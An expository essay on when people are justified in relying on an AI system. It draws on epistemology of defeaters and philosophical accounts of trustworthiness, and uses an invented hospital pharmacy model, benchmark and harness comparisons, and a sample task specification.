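# Judging whether an AI system can be relied on for a given task, and what defeats that reliance

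## Reliance, justification and defeat

People rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they act on its output or believe something because of it. Whether they are right to do so depends on the task. The same system may draft letters well but add figures badly, and an error rate that hardly matters in a letter could be fatal in a prescription. New information can also weaken the evidence that a system does a task well, such as the discovery that its training data included the test questions. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, call a consideration that removes or weakens a justification a defeater. They developed the concept mostly for beliefs based on eyesight and hearsay.

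To see how the vocabulary carries over, suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to check whether two drugs interact. A pharmacist enters the drugs' names, the model returns "no interaction", and a patient receives both.

### Three separate questions

The pharmacist relies on the model if she hands over the drugs because of its answer, whatever her private opinion of it. The model is trustworthy for the task if it has a disposition to do the task, to a stated standard, in the conditions of this hospital. Accounts of trustworthiness differ, however, and some require more than performance. Her reliance is justified if her evidence about the model supports it and there is no undefeated defeater for it.

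Whether a system is trustworthy and whether a person is justified in relying on it are separate questions. A pharmacist who picks an excellent model because she likes the company's logo relies on a trustworthy system without justification. Her colleague may be fully justified in relying on a bad model if he has read a seemingly careful test report that, unknown to him, the supplier falsified. Someone reviewing an incident therefore has to assess the model and the person's reasons for relying on it separately, because a bad outcome doesn't by itself show that either was at fault.

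### Two accounts of justification

Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified. Reliabilists say it depends on the process that produced the belief. Alvin Goldman set out this view in 1979, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) states its central claim, that a belief is justified if it results from a process with a high truth-ratio, meaning that most of the beliefs the process produces are true. Eyesight and memory are such processes, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. The required ratio is vague, but it must be a good deal higher than 0.5 and can be less than 1. Inferred beliefs need a further condition, because even sound reasoning yields bad conclusions from bad premises. An inferred belief is justified if its premises were justified and the reasoning is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to truths when it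 starts from truths.

Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, describe evidentialism as the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the reasons for and against it in the person's total evidence, not just in a favourable part of it.

These accounts differ on two well-known cases. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. This power alone leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The process is reliable, yet most people hesitate to call the belief justified. In the other case, an evil demon gives people perceptions exactly like ours, but all false. Their processes are unreliable, yet their evidence seems as good as ours. The pharmacist with a taste for logos resembles Norman, and her colleague with the falsified report resembles the demon's victims.

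Reliabilists have replies to both cases, and the dispute is open. It matters less than one might expect to a person deciding whether to use a model. She cannot observe the model's true success rate directly, so even if she is a convinced reliabilist, she has to work from evidence about it. She also faces a problem that reliabilists know well. A single process fits many descriptions, each with its own success rate. Similarly, she has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases whose success rate she applies to the present case, and different choices can give different rates.

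### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Most justification is defeasible, meaning that new information can remove it even though the old evidence remains. The philosopher John Pollock gave the classic account of how this happens. His *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001) defines two kinds of defeater for cases where P is a defeasible reason for believing Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true or, loosely, a reason to think that P is no sign of Q in the present circumstances.

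Beddor's *Reasons for Reliabilism* adapts Pollock's example of an object that looks red. Lori sees a wall that looks red and believes that it is red. She then learns that hidden red lamps are shining on it. The wall would look red under those lamps whatever its colour, so she no longer has a good reason to think it is red, but she has no reason to think it is another colour either. The information about the lamps is an undercutting defeater. If the decorator had instead told her that he painted the wall white, that would have been a rebutting defeater.

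Another of Pollock's cases, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, is closer to that of a language model because it concerns a source that makes statements. An ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable acquaintance then warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning undermines only the inference from Herbert's report to its truth. It is still certain that Herbert made the report, and the warning is no evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

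The two kinds of defeater call for different responses in the pharmacy. If the model's output is "no interaction" and a standard handbook lists a dangerous one, the pharmacist has a rebutting defeater and a reason not to dispense the drugs together. If she learns instead that the model makes up answers about rarely prescribed drugs, she has an undercutting defeater. She then knows no more about the pair than she did before she asked, and it may still be safe. The undercutting defeater affects every answer about a rarely prescribed drug, while the handbook entry concerns a single pair. Rebutting defeaters can also add up to an undercutting one, because a run of answers that the handbook contradicts is evidence about the model as well as about the drugs.

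Pollock also describes the inference behind such reliance, which he calls the statistical syllogism. If c is an F, and the probability that an F is a G is at least r, where r is above 0.5, then there is a defeasible reason to believe that c is a G, and the reason is stronger when r is higher. Believing what people tell us is an instance, since it depends on a high probability that what a speaker asserts is true. The pharmacist's reasoning is another, with "answer from this model to a question about drug interactions" as F and "correct" as G. The inference is undercut if c is also an H, and the probability that something both F and H is G differs from the probability for F alone. Once the pharmacist knows that the model's success rate is different for children, a good average over all interaction questions does not justify trusting its answer about a child's dose.

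### Partial defeat and restored justification

Defeat comes in degrees. Pollock once treated it as all or nothing but changed his view because of lottery examples. If a lottery has ten tickets, and ticket 1 has one chance in a million while the other nine share the rest equally, it seems safe to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. In a lottery of 10,000 tickets where ticket 1 has the same chance, every other ticket is also very unlikely to win. One can then argue that ticket 1 will win, because some ticket must win and each of the others will almost certainly lose. This argument is too weak to defeat the conclusion that ticket 1 will lose, but it is much stronger than its counterpart in the small lottery, so the conclusion seems less secure. Pollock calls such weak counterarguments diminishers.

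Pollock offers a formula for their effect. Let x be the strength of the argument for a conclusion, y the strength of the argument against it, and J(x, y) the justification that remains. These strengths are not probabilities. With no counterargument, the justification is undiminished, so J(x, 0) = x. A counterargument at least as strong as the argument removes all justification, so J(x, y) = 0 when y ≥ x. He then assumes that adding the same amount to both strengths does not change J, so when x > y, J(x, y) = J(x − y, 0) = x − y. The lotteries do little to support exact subtraction, which depends on this last assumption, but they support the weaker claim that a doubt can reduce a justification without destroying it. A single credible complaint about the model should make the pharmacist somewhat less ready to rely on it, even if one complaint is no reason to switch it off.

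A defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose that Lori heard about the red lamps from an acquaintance, Sal, and that another acquaintance, Anne, then gives her compelling evidence that Sal is a compulsive liar. Anne's evidence is a defeater-defeater, so Lori may go back to believing that the wall is red. Beddor sets out an early procedure of Pollock's that reaches this result in rounds. In round 0, all three lines of reasoning stand: Lori's from the look of the wall, the one from Sal's warning, and the one from Anne's evidence. In each later round, a line stands unless a line that stood in the previous round defeats it. In round 1, Sal's line defeats Lori's, Anne's defeats Sal's, and Anne's stands. In round 2, Lori's line stands again because Sal's did not stand in round 1, and nothing changes after that.

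A defeater-defeater can work even when the original defeater is true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look blue and then learns that a blue light shines on them. He carries one out of the light and it still looks blue. The light is still shining on the other widgets, but it no longer counts against his belief. When a belief came from a system, regaining justification for the belief does not always restore justification for relying on the system. Suppose the pharmacist hears that the model is weak on rarely prescribed drugs. If she looks the pair up in the handbook, her belief about the drugs is justified again, but it now rests on the handbook. If she instead learns that the warning concerned an older model that the hospital has never used, she regains her justification for relying on the model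 itself.

### Why a warning troubles reliabilism

Defeat is difficult to explain for simple reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat* (Beddor, 2015) describes Consuela, who sees a red vase in good light. A usually reliable informant tells her, wrongly, that it is a white vase under a red lamp. She has no reason to distrust him, but she ignores him and still believes the vase is red. Most people judge that she is no longer justified. But her eyesight is as reliable as it was before the warning, so simple reliabilism implies that her belief is still justified.

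A reliabilist could respond by describing the process differently. Perhaps the process Consuela uses after the warning is "using vision while disregarding testimony that vision is misleading", which could well be unreliable. Beddor replies that the reliabilist would need a suitable redescription for every case of defeat, and that the leading proposals for sorting processes into types do not supply them. Ordinary people would say that Consuela used her eyes, so sorting processes as they do would not produce the new description. Describing a process only by the causes of the belief would leave out the testimony, because Consuela disregarded it.

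The standard answer, which also goes back to Goldman, adds a no-defeaters condition and explains defeat in terms of an alternative reliable process. A person's belief is defeated if and only if she has available a reliable (or conditionally reliable) process that would have led her not to hold the belief, had she used it as well as the one she did use. Consuela's belief is defeated because she could have taken her informant at his word, and she would then have given it up. Goldman meant "available" narrowly, to include such things as recalling evidence and thinking through what follows from it, but not new research.

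Beddor objects that the test depends on what a person would believe, whereas defeat depends on what she has good reason to believe. Harry sees a tree and believes that there is a tree in front of him. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, as a sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe, and he admires the Unger of that time enough to follow the advice. If Harry had used this ability, he would have suspended judgement about the tree. By Goldman's test his belief is defeated, even though he isn't thinking about Unger and can see the tree clearly. The test also fails in the other direction. Clarence believes on good testimony that a department will have a job to offer. The head of the department then tells him that the search is off, but Clarence hates this man so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe it. No available process would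 have changed his mind, so the test doesn't count his belief as defeated, though it surely is.

Beddor has since accepted that a test based on what a process is disposed to produce can handle Clarence's case. He maintains the objection about Harry and adds that Goldman's test gives the wrong result for Lori. If Anne's evidence against Sal is misleading, trusting Sal is still a reliable and available process, so Lori's belief still counts as defeated under the test even after Anne has restored Lori's justification.

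Beddor, and Graham and Lyons, respond by keeping Pollock's structure and defining its parts in reliabilist terms. For Beddor, a reason is a state that a reliable process can take as its input. For Graham and Lyons, a person has a warrant for a claim, roughly, if a good process available to her, working only on states she is already in, would probably yield that claim. An undercutting defeater is then a warrant for thinking one's other warrants inadequate. Simion criticises both accounts in *Defeat*. Against Beddor, she imagines a device in someone's head that produces a true belief from an encyclopaedia, such as a fact about the Battle of Hastings, whenever its owner sees a cow. The process is very reliable, but seeing a cow is not a reason to hold that belief.

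Each of these repairs is open to dispute, but all parties accept the verdict the repairs try to explain, that a good record is no longer enough by itself after a credible warning. A supplier does not adequately answer a report of a specific fault by repeating the model's overall accuracy, unless the accuracy figures already covered the cases in which the fault is supposed to appear.

### Evidence a person ought to have heeded

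Writers use the phrase "normative defeater" in two senses. In Jennifer Lackey's sense, it is a proposition that a person ought to believe, given evidence she already has, and that would count against another of her beliefs if she did. In Lackey's example, an optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice rejects this without good reason and, on her way out, believes that she sees a car crash. In the other sense, a normative defeater is evidence that the person does not have but should have, such as a letter under a doormat where she had reason to look.

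Graham and Lyons agree that Alice has lost her justification but deny that Lackey's category explains why. First, the optometrist's report already undermines Alice's evidence, so a duty to believe what he said adds nothing. Second, evidence usually permits a belief without requiring it, so a theory that recognises defeat only where a belief is required will count too few defeaters. Their third and strongest objection is a case in which David hears from Edwina that it is raining and from Fiona that it is not, and has no reason to trust one over the other. His belief that it is raining is defeated. On Lackey's account, that could only be because he ought to believe that it is not raining, but he clearly ought to suspend judgement.

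They also reject Lackey's claim that a baseless belief can defeat a well-founded one. Philosophers remain divided on this. If they are right to reject it, a pharmacist who distrusts all computers without evidence is prejudiced but has no defeater.

Evidence that a person lacks but should have is harder to account for. Simion's example is a doctor near retirement who has stopped reading the journals and still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, long after his profession learned that bacteria do. Intuitively, he is not justified, although a patient who heard the same thing from a doctor years ago may be. Sanford Goldberg explains the difference by what others may legitimately expect of a doctor. Simion objects that social expectations can be unjust or foolish, and instead explains the difference by the function of the doctor's role, which includes keeping up with the field. She points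 out that Graham and Lyons's account has trouble with this case because it counts only states the person is already in. They set that limit so that owning an unopened encyclopaedia does not give someone warrant for everything in it.

This problem arises in a hospital when a supplier's safety notice about the model sits unread in the pharmacist's inbox. On Goldberg's or Simion's view, the unread notice can still defeat her justification, whereas on a stricter view her belief remains justified, though she has failed in her job. The disagreement matters mainly to someone judging her afterwards. Someone still deciding whether to rely on the model has the same reason to open the notice on either view.

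### A flaw and the evidence of a flaw

A fact about a system and a person's evidence of that fact can have different effects on what the person knows and is justified in believing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two uses of "defeater" on this basis. For example, a visitor may judge the colour of some widgets while a blue light is shining on them. Some philosophers count the light as a defeater even if he is unaware of it. It can prevent him from knowing the widgets' colour, but it leaves his belief justified. Others count only his belief about the light or his experience of it as a defeater, and this can remove his justification.

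A flaw makes an AI system less trustworthy even if nobody knows about it, but a person's justification for relying on the system is weakened by evidence of a flaw, even when that evidence is mistaken. Suppose the supplier changes the pharmacy's model overnight, so that it now misses interactions in patients with kidney disease, and nobody at the hospital could have known. The model has become less trustworthy, but the pharmacist is as justified in relying on it the next morning as she was the day before. Suppose instead that the model hasn't changed, but a normally careful auditor tests the wrong model and mistakenly reports this fault. Like Alice, the pharmacist now has less justification for her reliance, and she should stop relying on the model for patients with kidney disease until someone clears the matter up.

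The remedy for a real flaw is to repair the system or narrow its task, while a false alarm calls for better evidence. Reliabilists would partly disagree, because on their view a hidden flaw that makes a process unreliable also makes the beliefs it produces unjustified. The evidential reading suits decisions better, because nobody can act on a flaw they have no sign of.

Five flaws recur in AI systems, and each undermines a different step in the reasoning from a system's output to a user's reliance on it. Pollock's work on reasoning in general covers three of these steps. The first, trusting an answer because of its source, is a statistical syllogism, which infers that something is probably true of one case because it is true of most cases of that kind. The second, from an average to a single case, fails when the case belongs to a group with a different success rate. The third, from past to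 present, weakens with time. If a property has probability ρ of lasting through one unit of time, its probability of lasting through t units is ρ^t, so something with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each week has only about a 59 per cent chance of surviving a year.

Evidence of any of the five is normally an undercutting defeater, but it can become a rebutting one. If the model's yes-or-no answers about some group of drugs are wrong more than half the time, an answer of "no interaction" is a reason to expect an interaction.

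| Flaw | Inference it attacks | Invented pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: a false or unsupported statement that a generative system presents as fact | From a fluent answer to a true one | The model cites a study of the two drugs that does not exist |
| Systematic bias: error that leans one way or falls on one kind of case | From the average to this case | The model does well overall but misses interactions with herbal remedies |
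| Distribution shift: a difference between the cases in training or testing and those the system now meets | From past to present | New drugs reach the ward after the hospital's test |
| Adversarial vulnerability: failure on inputs that someone chooses to cause it | From ordinary inputs to chosen ones | Someone words a request so that a dangerous pair comes back as safe |
| Miscalibration: a mismatch between stated confidence and frequency of being right | From confidence to accuracy | Answers marked "certain" are wrong as often as the others |

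## Trustworthy for what, and by whose standard

How much any of these flaws matters depends on the task and on the standard the system has to meet. A single system's results can vary widely between tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, has these scores on three tests:

| Test | What the system has to do | What earns marks | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
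| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions | Finishing levels in as few actions as a human baseline | 79% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write changes to software | Changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete real freelance projects | Work at least as good as a human professional's | 41.3% |

The ARC-AGI-3 score comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and the other two from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

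These percentages are on different scales. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took. A system can therefore finish every game and still lose marks for taking too many actions. The Remote Labor Index counts whole projects, and the Center for AI Safety calls the result an automation rate in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Full marks would mean matching an ordinary person's efficiency on the first test and a paid professional's quality on every project in the second. These two scores therefore do not show that Fable 5.2 is about twice as good at games as at freelance work. A pharmacist also cannot convert any of the three scores into the probability that the model's next answer about two drugs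 is right.

The ranking of two models on a single test can depend on how it is scored. Anthropic's page includes AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with two kinds of score. When graders use a fixed list of criteria, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1 per cent to 61.2. On the Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult tasks but uses Opus 5.5 for editing, which he thinks it does better. A model's position as its maker's most capable is a poor reason to choose it for a particular job.

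### The same model in different setups

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

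ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups in its account of an earlier model. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model retains only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, its score in the standard setup fell to 17.5 per cent, whereas in the adapted setup it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort level.

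A change of setup can reverse the ranking of two models. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scores 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 per cent, but in ARC Prize's *Results* list, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72 per cent. The list does not label the setups, but its entry for GPT-6 matches that model's adapted score, so the other entries are probably adapted scores too.

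Outside teams have produced similar jumps. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against what happens in the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with the harness and 13.33 per cent without it. The team reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which may account for some of the gain but probably not most of it. Neither the model nor the harness can play the games by itself, so it is more accurate to credit GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent to both than to the harness alone, as The Next Web does in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

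According to ARC Prize, one of the two setups shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* adds that commercial developers tune a harness to each model. A hospital instead needs to know how the model performs inside the pharmacy's software, with the drug database and instructions the hospital has given it.

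The hospital also needs to know which model is answering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's page for Fable, one of the company's Opus models answers many queries on these subjects instead. If some questions about drugs trigger the safeguards, a pharmacist could be relying on Fable's test results while reading an Opus model's answers.

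### Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Once the task and the setup are settled, someone still has to decide which mistakes count and how well the system must perform. Philosophers disagree about where this standard comes from, and some deny that AI systems can be trustworthy at all.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) trace this denial to Annette Baier's account of trust between people. For Baier, a reliable person fulfils her commitments, while a trustworthy person fulfils them out of goodwill towards whoever is trusting her. This explains why people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but only disappointed when something they relied on fails. On this view, the pharmacist can rely on a language model but cannot trust it, at least until systems have a will of their own.

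Fei Song accepts this conclusion about current AI but points out that AI systems belong to networks that include people. Song argues that we can and should trust such a network if the people in it are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Song also argues that if AI systems could be trustworthy, they could betray us, which seems absurd.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to Song. As they reconstruct it, Song's argument is that if a system is trustworthy, people are permitted to trust it; if they are permitted to trust it, they can; and if they can trust it, it can betray them. Kelp and Simion reject the first step because a prankster could plant evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is a fraud, and then nobody ought to trust her. Similarly, a mistaken audit can make it wrong to rely on a good model.

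They also doubt that betrayal by an AI system is absurd. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring some tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he doesn't owe anyone sandwiches. An expectation about what someone ought to do therefore distinguishes trust from prediction. People can have such expectations of an AI system if there are norms for how it ought to work. The pharmacist may predict that the model will answer politely, but she has grounds for complaint if it misses a drug interaction.

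Ordinary speech also supports Kelp and Simion. People say that they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, and anyone who thinks artefacts cannot be trusted has to explain why this talk is mistaken. Kelp and Simion argue less convincingly that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy now, because AI diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do and patients may refuse to rely on systems they don't trust. That is a reason to help patients accept good systems, but it does not show that "trustworthy" is the right word for those systems.

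Their objection to Song's proposal matters more in practice. A network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine is reliable, and it would still meet Song's condition for trusting it. A hospital, its supplier and their model form such a network, so checking each part separately would not show that the whole treats patients fairly.

Whether a pharmacist says she trusts the model or only relies on it matters less than these arguments might suggest, because either way she has to know how reliable it is, and by what standard. The goodwill view is useful in one respect, because it directs questions about motives to those who have them, the supplier and the hospital's managers.

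### Commitments, contracts and functions

Hawley's account of trustworthiness does not require goodwill. She holds that people are trustworthy if they avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, whatever their motives. They must therefore choose their commitments carefully and carry them out diligently. AI systems make no promises, but one might treat what a system is designed to do as its commitments.

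Simion and Kelp object that this is too lenient on bad designs. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. Because it does everything its design requires, it would count as no less trustworthy than a system that does recognise them. Hawley could answer that taking on a role brings further commitments, and that any cancer-diagnosis system ought to recognise simple tumours. But only particular products have design plans, not cancer-diagnosis systems in general, so the extra commitments would need another source. Hawley's account also implies that one can be trustworthy by committing to almost nothing. That may be true of a cautious person, but not of a self-driving car that refuses every destination.

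Jacovi and colleagues (2021) base trust in AI on a contract, which may be explicit or implicit. Calling a model trustworthy is therefore incomplete without specifying which contract it is supposed to fulfil. In the pharmacy, an explicit contract might be the supplier's written claim that the model covers every drug on a given list. The implicit contract would include whatever a pharmacist can reasonably expect of a product sold for checking interactions. Implicit terms also cover the tumour example, because anyone who buys a cancer-diagnosis system expects it to recognise simple tumours, whatever the manual promises. People are most likely to dispute these implicit terms after an accident, and the patient who took the drugs may have had no part in setting them.

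Simion and Kelp hold that an AI system's trustworthiness depends on its obligations, which come from its functions. A system is maximally trustworthy to do something if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do it, and more trustworthy the closer it comes to this. Its design function comes from what its designers intended, and its etiological function comes from its history. Knives, for example, have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. In their view, the etiological function takes priority when the two conflict. Cancer-diagnosis systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that misses simple tumours fails to meet its obligations even if it matches its design perfectly.

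On this account, the basic notion is being trustworthy to do a particular thing. When people call someone "a trustworthy babysitter", or just "trustworthy", Simion and Kelp say that context, including the speakers' practical interests, determines which tasks count and how strong the disposition must be for each. A doctor's patients and the people with a stake in her hospital may have different tasks in mind when they call her a trustworthy physician. Likewise, a supplier and a pharmacist could both call a model trustworthy and mean different things.

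One of Dong-yong Choi's two objections to the account is that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion agree, and give the example of a satellite navigation unit that nobody installs in a car. It never guides anyone, but it violates no obligation, because a device ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. A buyer therefore needs to know what the supplier counts as normal conditions. If those conditions include only typed drug names, a failure on handwritten ones may not count against the model, however much the pharmacy depends on handwriting.

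Choi's other objection is that someone who tends to do more than duty requires seems more trustworthy than someone who does only what is required. Kelp and Simion reply that, on most views, there is still some obligation to perform such acts. They also compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. A parent may prefer the nursery with stickers, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. Similarly, a pleasant interface may be a good reason to buy one model over another without being evidence that the model does the task.

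### The recommender objection

A system can fulfil its function very well and still do harm. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, gives the example of YouTube's recommender system. YouTube optimised it to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue, and researchers have found that it recommends a disproportionate amount of conspiracy content. If every function creates obligations, the system is maximally trustworthy as long as it is as good as possible at keeping people watching, a conclusion Carter regards as plainly wrong.

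Simion and Kelp could instead count only the function of representing the world accurately, which a cancer-diagnosis system has. That would exclude the recommender, but it would also exclude AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful code. Carter sees no good reason to put the two in the same class.

Carter also denied in 2023 that ChatGPT had the function of representing the world accurately, because OpenAI had optimised it for fluent conversation even where fluency and accuracy conflicted. Newer models may differ, but general-purpose models continue to exist because they do many things for many people, and nothing in that history makes the pharmacy's task of checking drug interactions their function. The function account therefore gives a clear standard for a purpose-built tumour detector, but the hospital has to define both the task and the standard for a general-purpose model.

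Kelp and Simion reply that all functions count and that the result is correct. On their view, the recommender is trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They add that a gang member who swiftly carries out his boss's order to kill is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. Similarly, they hold that the spread of conspiracy theories gives people reason to use the recommender cautiously, modify it or stop using it, but does not affect how trustworthy it is.

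This removes the apparent paradox, since nobody who keeps the task in mind would rely on the recommender for sound information. But the gang member is trustworthy from his boss's point of view, and his reliability doesn't help his victims. The recommender's function likewise serves the company, so learning that it works perfectly doesn't help a viewer decide whether to believe the videos.

Rune Nyrup, who raises the same objection, thinks the function account goes wrong because it starts from simple tools. A knife's function normally serves its user's interests, but a company can build an AI system to serve interests opposed to the user's. Nyrup imagines two recommenders. The designers of the first wanted it to reduce political polarisation as well as hold attention, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The designers of the second wanted it only to hold attention, which it does very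 well. Only the second fulfils all its functions, so the function account seems to rank the two the wrong way round. Kelp and Simion can avoid this by comparing the systems one task at a time, but an overall ranking would still require someone to decide which tasks matter.

### Standards drawn from social roles

Nyrup also treats trustworthiness as a disposition to meet obligations, but derives those obligations from the norms that should govern the system's role in a social practice, allowing for any changes the system itself brings about. Medical diagnosis, for example, guides treatment but also helps patients understand their condition and plan their lives. A diagnostic system need not explain its results if doctors still understand the patient's case well enough to do so themselves. If doctors come to depend on the system so heavily that they lose this understanding, the system must then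 provide explanations.

Simion and Kelp set a different requirement for a diagnostic system. They think it need not be especially explainable to patients, because laypeople would gain little understanding from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis. But they think a credit-scoring system should be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their chances. A hospital that adopted Nyrup's account would have to track how its doctors' understanding changed after it introduced the system, because testing the system alone would not reveal this.

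Kelp and Simion doubt that social roles solve the recommender problem. The recommender's social function may be to suggest watchable videos, in which case it can perform its role perfectly and still spread conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognises that practices can have unjust ends and suggests defining a social practice as one that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that recommending videos might then not be a social practice, which would leave the system with no role to give it obligations. They also think that if machines became subject to moral norms by taking over human roles, the norms would apply to factory machinery too, which they find implausible.

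The objection about unjust practices is serious, and Nyrup leaves the details of a solution open. The comparison with factory machinery is a weaker objection, because Nyrup does not claim that AI systems take on all the obligations of the people they replace, or that they are morally responsible. A machine that replaces a welder can be held to the same standard for a sound weld without being a moral agent.

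### Whose interests the standard serves

Neither side would advise a viewer to rely on the recommender for accurate news. They disagree about whether its harmful effects make it less trustworthy or are only reasons to change or avoid it. A buyer doesn't have to settle that disagreement, but does need to know who benefits when the system meets its standard.

Suppose the supplier of the model in the pharmacy example loses customers whenever the model raises too many false alarms, so the supplier adjusts it to answer "no interaction" in doubtful cases. The adjustment is an improvement by the supplier's standard, and a pharmacist with a long queue may prefer it too. Patients are worse off, because a missed interaction can do far more harm than a few minutes' delay. A human pharmacist who kept quiet about doubtful cases to please her customers would be failing in her role.

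More testing would not resolve this conflict, because the supplier and the patient could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model is good enough. In its task specification, the written statement of what the model is for, the hospital therefore has to name whose interests the standard serves. For a drug safety check, these should be the patient's. Even then, the hospital cannot just demand as many warnings as possible, because false alarms can also harm patients, either by denying them a useful drug or by becoming so frequent that pharmacists start to ignore real warnings.

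## Writing down the task, its context and the tolerable error

In its task specification, the hospital has to write down whose interests count, what it wants to learn from the model, in what conditions, and how often it can accept a wrong answer. It should do this before anyone tests the model, because people who have seen the results can adjust the task to fit them.

### The fields of a specification

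A usable specification has eight fields. This one is for the invented pharmacy:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do these two medicines interact dangerously in this patient? |
| Inputs | Two names from the hospital's list, which includes herbal remedies, and the patient's age and kidney function |
| Users and people affected | Trained hospital pharmacists; patients and the doctors who prescribe for them |
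| Operating conditions | At the dispensary, day and night, with a standard handbook within reach |
| Excluded uses | Doses, combinations of three or more medicines, direct advice to patients |
| Exact version | The model and its release date, its settings and instructions, the drug database and its date |
| What happens next | After "no interaction", the pharmacist dispenses; after "interaction", she calls the doctor |
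| Tolerable error rate | Below 1% for "no interaction"; a separate limit for false alarms |

The question should be narrow enough for an expert to mark each answer right or wrong. "Should this patient have both drugs?" is too broad, because doctors sometimes prescribe two interacting drugs on purpose and monitor the patient. The task description should specify the inputs just as precisely, since a model that does well on generic drug names may do worse on brand names or abbreviations.

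The specification should include the users because the same output can lead one person to a true belief and another to a false one. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that the whole process, from the computation to the user's belief, has to be reliable. If the hospital tests only the model, it will learn little about whether pharmacists misread the model's answers.

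The robot also shows why operating conditions matter. Its developers designed its radiation map for radiation from solid objects. In a contaminated laboratory the source may not be solid, and a police officer who doesn't know this limit could misread the map. The specification should describe such limits so that a user on the spot can recognise when they apply.

Excluded uses need particular care with a language model, because it will usually answer whatever anyone types. A pharmacist who has just had a good answer about a drug interaction may ask about the dose as well. Software that accepts only two drug names from a list prevents this better than a sentence in the manual.

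The version field has to cover the harness as well as the model, since a change to either can change the results. A supplier's product may also run on another company's model. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), monitoring may have to cover another company's underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

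The discussion paper also contains a scale for what happens after an output, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. At the lowest level, the system only informs, for example by giving a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. The next level is outputs that direct an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care, followed by actions the system takes under a health professional's supervision, and finally fully autonomous action. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", so wording alone does not determine its level. For example, a pharmacist deciding whether to dispense two drugs together will treat "no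 interaction" as permission, even though it contains no advice.

### How official frameworks fix the context

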